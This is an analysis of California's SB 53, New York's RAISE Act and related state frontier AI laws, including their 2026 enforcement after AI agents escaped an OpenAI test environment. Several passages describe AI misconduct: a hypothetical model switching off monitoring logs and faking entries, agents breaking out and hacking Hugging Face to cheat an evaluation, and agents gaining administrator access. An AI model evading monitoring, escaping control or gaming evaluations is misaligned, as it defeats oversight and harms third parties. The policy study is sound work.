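Some of these provisions survived well into 2025. Earlier versions of the bill, collected on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required outside audits from 2030 and required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The legislature had dropped the audits by September 5, when it rewrote the bill and replaced the testing requirement with a duty to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. The rewrite also sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, and protected fewer employees as whistleblowers.

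The bill texts show what changed but not who asked for the changes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of SB 53 to tech industry lobbying, while the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* emphasized the governor's working group. Both probably mattered. Wiener also needed Governor Newsom's signature, and Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his views carried great weight even without a formal request. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

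The resulting law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), works mainly through the safety framework, in which a large frontier developer must explain how it handles ten subjects. These include how it recognizes dangerous capabilities, decides whether its precautions are good enough for release, uses outside testers, and protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model getting around human oversight.

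The state does not set the standard that a framework must meet, but a developer that breaks its published framework violates the law. A developer can loosen its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Penalties for breaking a framework give developers an incentive to keep it vague, because promising a lot exposes them to penalties that vague promises would avoid.

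With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Roughly every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. SB 1047 did not require a regular report of this kind. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

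The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

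This is much narrower than SB 1047, which would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation, but that law helps less if the company has done nothing illegal. SB 53 is fairly strong for the employees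 it covers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. An early version published by the New York State Senate required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Neither provision was in the bill the legislature passed on June 12, 2025.

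The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still resembled SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A developer had to put safeguards in place, keep test records that others could replicate, and show the attorney general its full safety protocol on request. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

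Governor Hochul then had a long time to bargain, because a New York governor can wait until the end of the year before asking the legislature to send over a bill it has passed. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that Hochul often uses this time to negotiate "chapter amendments". In these deals, the legislature's leaders agree to change the law in the next session, and the governor signs the original bill on that understanding.

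Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. In the accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature on changes she called clarifications. The State Senate approved them 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed them on March 27.

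The amendments did more than clarify the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article containing the act and replaced it with one taken largely from SB 53. The new article dropped the ban on deployment, the duty to have safeguards, and the duty to keep replicable test records. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and no longer allowed the attorney general to seek a court order against a developer.

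Hochul's concern about specificity was fair, since the original act never explained when a risk became unreasonable. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards in negligence cases, and the legislature could have written a definition. Instead, the amended act no longer requires models to meet any safety standard.

The rewrite did strengthen the law in a few places. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also notes that the original counted harm done by other people only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and those activities were a substantial factor in it. Now a risk counts if the developer would "materially contribute" to the harm.

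New York also went further than California. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, and pay the office's costs. The office can write regulations and may consider new reporting and publication requirements. This power could matter more than any other difference, because it lets New York tighten its disclosure rules without passing another law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

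### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with a frontier model and over $100 million in total training costs | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
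| What they publish | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety protocol | As in SB 53, with more detail |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, including theft of weights | The four kinds listed above | Critical harm, and events that demonstrably raise its risk | As in SB 53 |
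| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | None | None |
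| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 2025, if signed | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

### One developer under both laws

Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in both states. The company earned $2 billion in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer in 2027.

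Before anything goes wrong, Larkspur must have a safety framework on its website and publish its risk summaries when it releases the model. One set of documents could probably satisfy both states if it includes the detail New York requires. Larkspur also sends both states regular summaries of risks from internal use. It must register in New York, which can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to register.

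At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, Larkspur's engineers discover that the model has been switching off the logs they use to monitor it and inserting fake entries to hide the gaps. It did this during ordinary programming work, not in a test. The company concludes that the behavior materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt, but this is still a critical safety incident of the fourth kind. Larkspur now has these deadlines:

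- **Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m.:** If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkspur must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Otherwise nothing is due yet.
- **Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m.:** Larkspur must report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services.
- **Tuesday, March 16:** Larkspur must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's reporting deadline runs from when Larkspur has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. In both states, the report can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a brief description, and say whether the event involved internal use.

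Neither law then requires Larkspur to switch off the model, fix it or warn its customers, although Larkspur must do whatever its own framework promises. The public may not hear about the incident, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

If Larkspur reports to neither state, it risks a first penalty of up to $1 million in each, which together would be at most 0.1 percent of its yearly revenue. It would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation from a lawsuit over a concealed incident.

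The result changes if Larkspur is a startup that has raised $5 billion from investors but earned only $100 million. It still has to report the incident and publish basic facts about its model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so neither attorney general could use them to fine Larkspur for failing to report the incident. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered the company fully if it had spent enough on training.

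### Whether the weaker laws were worth accepting

The sponsors argued that some law was needed urgently. When New York enacted the RAISE Act, Gounardes's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, cited a growing view among experts that "the policy window to address severe risks may close soon". Wiener had already seen a stronger bill fail to become law in 2024. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project formally sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Part of the AI safety movement therefore backed the narrower approach from the start.

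SB 53's findings contain a second argument. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them disclosed enough, and a company can end a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. The law makes publication compulsory and lets the state penalize companies that break their commitments. Ziosi and colleagues add that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence for writing better rules later.

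Critics can use the same findings against the law. If the leading companies were already publishing frameworks, SB 53 mostly requires them to continue. According to Winshell's headline, California had traded away "safety and liability provisions", and the texts support this. A developer can release a model it believes is very dangerous and still comply with both laws, as long as its framework allows the release and the developer describes the danger honestly.

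SB 1047's ban would not have been a complete safeguard either, because no official would have had to approve a model before its release. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the judgment was unreasonable, perhaps after the model was in use. Still, the threat of damages and a court order would have given developers a reason to be careful that a $1 million penalty does not provide.

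The sponsors have the stronger argument on California. Newsom had shown he was willing to veto, the Assembly had lacked the votes to override, and a disclosure law was better than another defeat. New York is harder to judge. Hochul never vetoed the RAISE Act, so nobody knows whether she would have accepted a version that kept the ban but defined it more precisely. By December 2025, however, she could point to a California law about to take effect, which made it harder to insist on a stricter one.

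Even supporters of the disclosure approach regard these laws as a beginning. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The legislature itself acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation.

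### Other states

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by November Ziosi and colleagues counted Illinois and New York as states with frameworks inspired by California's.

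## How California's law worked in its first year

In July 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) left a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The law's drafters had feared that AI models would do something like this. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* with which the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November.

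SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the hack met the law's reporting threshold.

### Why the hack fell outside the law

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a developer to report only four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each kind with the hack.

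| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury | A break-in, but no known deaths or injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no known damage near $1 billion and no mass casualties | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known deaths or injuries | No |
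| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI | Arguable |

The hack fit the description of a catastrophic risk in two ways, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but it was too small to qualify. Below the catastrophic level, the clause on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury. A model could therefore escape and destroy $900 million worth of data without creating a duty to report, provided it didn't hurt or deceive anyone.

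The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm, and it offers the best argument that OpenAI should have reported. But an agent that leaves through a security hole has not necessarily deceived anyone. The argument would be much stronger if the agents had faked activity records to hide their absence. The clause also exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, and tests are rarely designed to provoke cheating.

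The last condition is that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that one break-in with limited damage doesn't meet this condition, while a critic could argue that hundreds of agents attacking together plainly does. The state's reading is defensible, but a different official might have decided the opposite. In practice the developer decides first, and it has little reason to report when in doubt.

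A second weakness is that SB 53 does not say how closely a developer must watch its models. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when the victim told the company. A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

### Wiener's complaint and the case for the law

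According to Pho, Wiener thinks that narrowing the original bill, SB 1047, was a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted it. Wiener is probably right about the reporting rules, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report some dangerous events before anybody was hurt.

SB 1047 would have been less likely to prevent the hack. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training and testing, and OpenAI was testing. The bill's other duties would have applied, including yearly outside audits and a safety protocol written before training. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was weak. The duty to be able to shut a model down would have helped less, because OpenAI did not know for days that it needed to shut anything down.

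Newsom promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge, according to Pho, but he also said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). California State Assembly staff had called it "a very light-touch approach".

Defenders of the law consider its light touch a strength. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the plan as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without freezing a technology of great scientific and economic value. On this view, the law is working as a first law should, because the hack exposed a gap that the legislature can now close. This is a fair defense of starting small, but it assumes that the law itself brings the evidence to light. In July, OpenAI instead disclosed the hack on its own initiative, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California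 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. It had three requests:

- The law should reach frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents.
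- Developers should have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The monitoring requirement would have addressed the most obvious failure in July. The value of the first request is harder to judge, because SB 53 already covers some internal use. But the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so whether it covers a model partway through training is open to argument.

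OpenAI also proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could both bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would presumably qualify, since the definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. In September OpenAI sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, including cases where a model might have made an online service less available, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If a model had knocked a hospital's website offline without reading any private data, OpenAI would therefore have notified the hospital, but the incident would not have counted as serious under OpenAI's proposed law.

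Some people suspected a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported one expert's view that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the costs, while competitors may not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

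OpenAI may well have wanted its rivals to bear costs that it was already paying, but this would not make the rules bad. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to the largest developers. If the new duties had the same limit, they would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest rivals, which can also afford them. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI.

The request left California's legislature only ten days before its August 31 deadline for passing bills that year. The gap in reporting evidently remained after the session, because on November 10 Ziosi and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve.

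Officials cannot close the gap without the legislature. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that earlier drafts of the law let the attorney general change these definitions by regulation. Even that power would not have helped here, because the hack fell outside a different definition, that of an incident.

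### The attorney general turns to older laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). SB 53 contains no power to demand documents, but Bonta could issue the subpoena because California law lets the heads of state departments do so when they investigate matters within their authority.

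Other states had moved sooner. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on August 24 as part of an investigation into OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). None of these states could enforce SB 53, so they did not need a frontier AI law to investigate a frontier developer.

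California Attorney General Rob Bonta had leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and needed his consent to restructure in 2025. In return, he obtained safety concessions, which he announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed reporting by Politico. California has no comparable leverage over companies that never asked its attorney general to approve a restructuring.

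In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act to end public nuisances, meaning harms to a whole community.

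In the November suit, Bonta is using these older laws to seek court orders as well as civil penalties, which are all he could seek under SB 53. The orders could change how OpenAI tests its models. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove that the hack was a critical safety incident.

SB 53 could still play a part, because a company can commit an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke are in that framework, the company may have violated SB 53 even though it had no duty to report the hack.

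No court has tested these allegations, some of which are serious. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the subpoenas have been slow to produce documents, but the investigation did reveal the count of more than 80 incidents, which no SB 53 filing would have made public.

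Days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Like Bonta, they relied on the Unfair Competition Law, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups write that companies were investigating thousands of such events. That figure is hard to compare with Bonta's 80 or OpenAI's 100 notices because each measures something different. A broad reporting rule would at least have required the companies to use a common definition.

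### What the state can check

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published two days before the advocacy groups sued, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Its approach depends on government bodies verifying companies' claims about their own precautions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that incidents like those of 2026 will probably become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

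ARI doubts that California can verify compliance with SB 53. It wrote in 2025 that the law has no systematic way to check, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 fit that prediction well. A victim and the developer revealed the hack, and the attorney general then investigated under his general powers.

The text of SB 53 also supports ARI's position. The state can read what developers publish and receives their confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but the law does not let it inspect a company, repeat a safety test or send in an evaluator. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full versions for five years, but SB 53 gives no official the right to demand them, so the state would again need a subpoena.

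Ziosi and colleagues concede part of this, since they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. They also single out three choices that the state has to make early on:

- which companies the rules should cover
- how detailed safety frameworks should be
- how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents

The July hack is most relevant to the last of these. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file a report itself. The office has to review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review the others. If it chose to review them all, the state would have a second source of information without needing a new law.

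Interpreting incident reports well takes people who understand frontier models, and the state competes for those people with the companies it oversees. Six contributors to the Carnegie report have changed jobs since working on it. One of them, Michael Chen, joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Two joined AI companies, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar going to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. Chen's move gives the office at least one person who has studied its new task closely, but one hire is little evidence that it could handle a hundred incident reports at once.

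### Whistleblowers

If the state cannot see what happens inside the companies, it depends heavily on employees to report it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections to employees whose jobs involve critical safety risks and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

That restriction matters in a case like the July hack. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment. The engineers who run the computers may be best placed to notice such signs, but their jobs may not include assessing catastrophic risk.

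Even for safety researchers, SB 53 protects only reports made to certain recipients. These include the attorney general, federal authorities, the researcher's superiors, and colleagues who do similar safety work and have the authority to investigate the problem. Journalists and outside safety evaluators are not included.

By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to Duball, who cited the Wall Street Journal. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, during reviews of the hack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI may be right about its procedures, and the employees may have other legal defenses. But if they were fired for what they told the evaluators, SB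 53's new protections would probably not help them, even though those protections cover safety staff.

The criticism can be overstated. The few employees in covered jobs have strong protection if they go to the attorney general, and in 2026 California's attorney general was willing to act on what he learned. The word "illusion" in Winshell's headline better describes the position of the many employees whose jobs aren't covered.

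### Information, conduct and harm

The law could have done good in 2026 by making new information public, changing how companies behave, or preventing harm. The evidence is best for new information, but even there it is modest. Large developers can no longer quietly stop publishing their safety frameworks, but the major ones were already publishing them before the law passed. The year's most important revelations came from OpenAI's disclosures, journalists and Bonta's lawsuit.

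OpenAI changed its conduct after the hack. Within a month, it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules, which Constantin attributes to the escapes.

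SB 53 may have contributed to OpenAI's caution, since a large developer that ignores a threshold in its published framework now breaks the law. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had just attacked another company by accident, several attorneys general were asking questions, and it was one of the companies that agreed to nonbinding safety commitments with the White House that autumn. It's hard to see how anyone could separate the law's influence from these other pressures.

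There is no good evidence that SB 53 prevented any harm. It did not stop the hack or the other break-ins of 2026. It might have prevented something worse, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, and one year without a catastrophe is too short a time to show that the law prevented one.

Incident reports are confidential, so the first official figures will be anonymized totals, due from 2027, that cover only critical safety incidents. If the state keeps to its view of the Hugging Face hack, its first summary could leave out the hack, the best-known AI safety failure of the year, and still be accurate.

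## Whether one state's rules can govern AI companies nationwide

California's SB 53 covers companies that sell the same AI models in every state. If those companies follow its rules everywhere, people in other states get the law's protection and bear its costs, even though they didn't elect the legislature that passed it. Political scientists call this spread of one state's rules the California effect. Whether it happens depends mostly on how much it costs a company to treat one state differently, and for AI that cost varies a great deal from rule to rule.

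### The California effect

The term comes from David Vogel, a political scientist whose 1995 book *Trading Up* looked at consumer and environmental rules in a global economy. Vogel argued that trade can make rules stricter. A producer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standard, and may then find it simplest to meet it everywhere. Many people expect trade to cause a "race to the bottom" instead, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's research, reports that nearly all scholars who have examined this claim dispute it.

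The idea has some support outside environmental policy. Greenhill and coauthors found that a country's labor rights depend on the labor rights of its trading partners, not on how much it trades overall. Their evidence concerns countries and factories, so it shows that such an effect exists but not that it will work for AI.

A company that faces a strict local rule can leave the market, sell a separate version there, or follow the rule everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes these choices for companies facing European Union rules, and the same reasoning applies to a state. The company follows the rule everywhere if both of these are true:

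- Following it everywhere costs less than keeping a separate version for the state.
- Following it everywhere costs less than the profit the company would lose by leaving the state.

The costs include lost sales as well as money spent.

### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a state requires developers to remove instructions for making dangerous viruses from their training data, and to test whether the model has learned them anyway. This costs a company $30 million a year. Selling the resulting model everywhere also loses the company $10 million from research customers in other states, so following the rule everywhere costs $40 million. Training and running a second model, so that only the state's customers get the restricted one, would cost $300 million on top of the $30 million. Leaving the state would cost $600 million in profit. The company follows the rule everywhere because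 that costs the least.

Now suppose the state requires chatbots to remind users every half hour that they are not talking to a person. Some users find this annoying and use the chatbot less, which costs the company $6 million in that state and would cost another $44 million if the reminder appeared in every state. The company instead spends $2 million to check where users are and show the reminder only in that state, so users elsewhere never see it.

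| Yearly cost (invented) | Rule on training | Rule on chatbot reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | $40 million | $50 million |
| Keep a separate version for the state | $330 million | $8 million |
| Leave the state | $600 million | $200 million |
| Cheapest choice | Follow it everywhere | Separate version |

Different numbers can reverse both results. If the company earned only $25 million in the state, it would leave instead of following the training rule. If the rule made the model so much worse at medicine that the company lost $400 million elsewhere, a second model would be cheaper. And if users in other states hardly minded the reminders, and showing them there cost only $1 million, the company wouldn't check locations.

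A company can also try to avoid being covered. Brookings describes a worry that developers will stay just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations or structure their business to stay under its revenue threshold. The largest companies can't plausibly get under the revenue threshold, but the computing threshold is easier to avoid. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25.

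### What this means for SB 53

SB 53's publication rules inform people nationwide, because anyone in the country can read a safety framework on a company's website. The incident reports, however, go to a California office and stay confidential, so officials in other states learn nothing from them. The whistleblower protections also have limited effect outside California, since a state's employment law mostly protects people who work in that state.

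California also has power over AI companies because many of their employees work there, an advantage that Vogel's theory doesn't depend on. Brookings argues that SB 53 effectively sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in the state, and Fortune (2025) made the same point when Newsom signed the law. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California has over 15 percent of the country's AI job postings. A company can stop selling in a state within days, but moving thousands of researchers takes years, and many of them would resign. New York and Illinois have less of this power.

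### Copying between legislatures

State rules also spread when other legislatures copy them. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the Illinois, California and New York laws as nearly identical. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

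According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the country's AI market. If this is right, a developer could avoid all three laws only by giving up two-fifths of its US sales. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework".

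The laws are alike partly because the same people worked on them. CSIS found that state lawmakers coordinated with each other, many of the same advocacy groups took part (some with the same funders), and the same few companies commented on every draft. Most of the state bills also took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That threshold is now state law, although Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

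Legislatures can add requirements to the laws they copy from other states. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York had dropped a similar requirement after negotiations with "heavy industry influence", in the words of NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the industry fought the Illinois bill too, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

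Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a risky model.

Two months later, Newsom signed two California bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

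Massachusetts may go further than any of them. Its Senate voted in July 2026 to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has nothing on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December, and the bill dies if they don't finish by January 5, 2027.

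Frontier rules have spread slowly outside these states. Connecticut enacted only whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a frontier safety bill in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but CSIS did not expect it to pass soon.

Rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, have spread much faster. California and New York passed the first two laws in 2025. Babwah Brennen counts 14 more in the first half of 2026, most of which build on the first two. Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of those 14 states, and Democrats in six.

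The cost comparison may explain part of this difference. A chatbot company can easily limit California's rules to California, so parents in Utah get no benefit from them until Utah passes its own law, while a Utah legislator worried about dangerous models already gets some benefit from SB 53. But chatbots that talk to children are also a more familiar problem than loss of control over AI, and Trump's December 2025 order did not target child safety laws.

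### From state law to a federal standard

State laws can also serve as drafts for Congress. The FRONTIER Act, for example, took its definition of a frontier model from SB 53. CSIS presents the states as a testing ground where the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law, and thinks Congress should learn from the results. But the states have mostly tested what a governor will sign. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was never tried, so the bill's failure doesn't show that the requirement wouldn't work.

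Once several states have acted, companies have more reason to ask Congress for a single standard. For example, in March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary framework in exchange, Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2026 it published a plan to write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, and only then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Other events may have contributed to this shift from voluntary to binding rules, such as the Senate's rejection of the moratorium and growing alarm about AI hacking, but the state laws gave OpenAI a reason to want a federal law and a text to start from.

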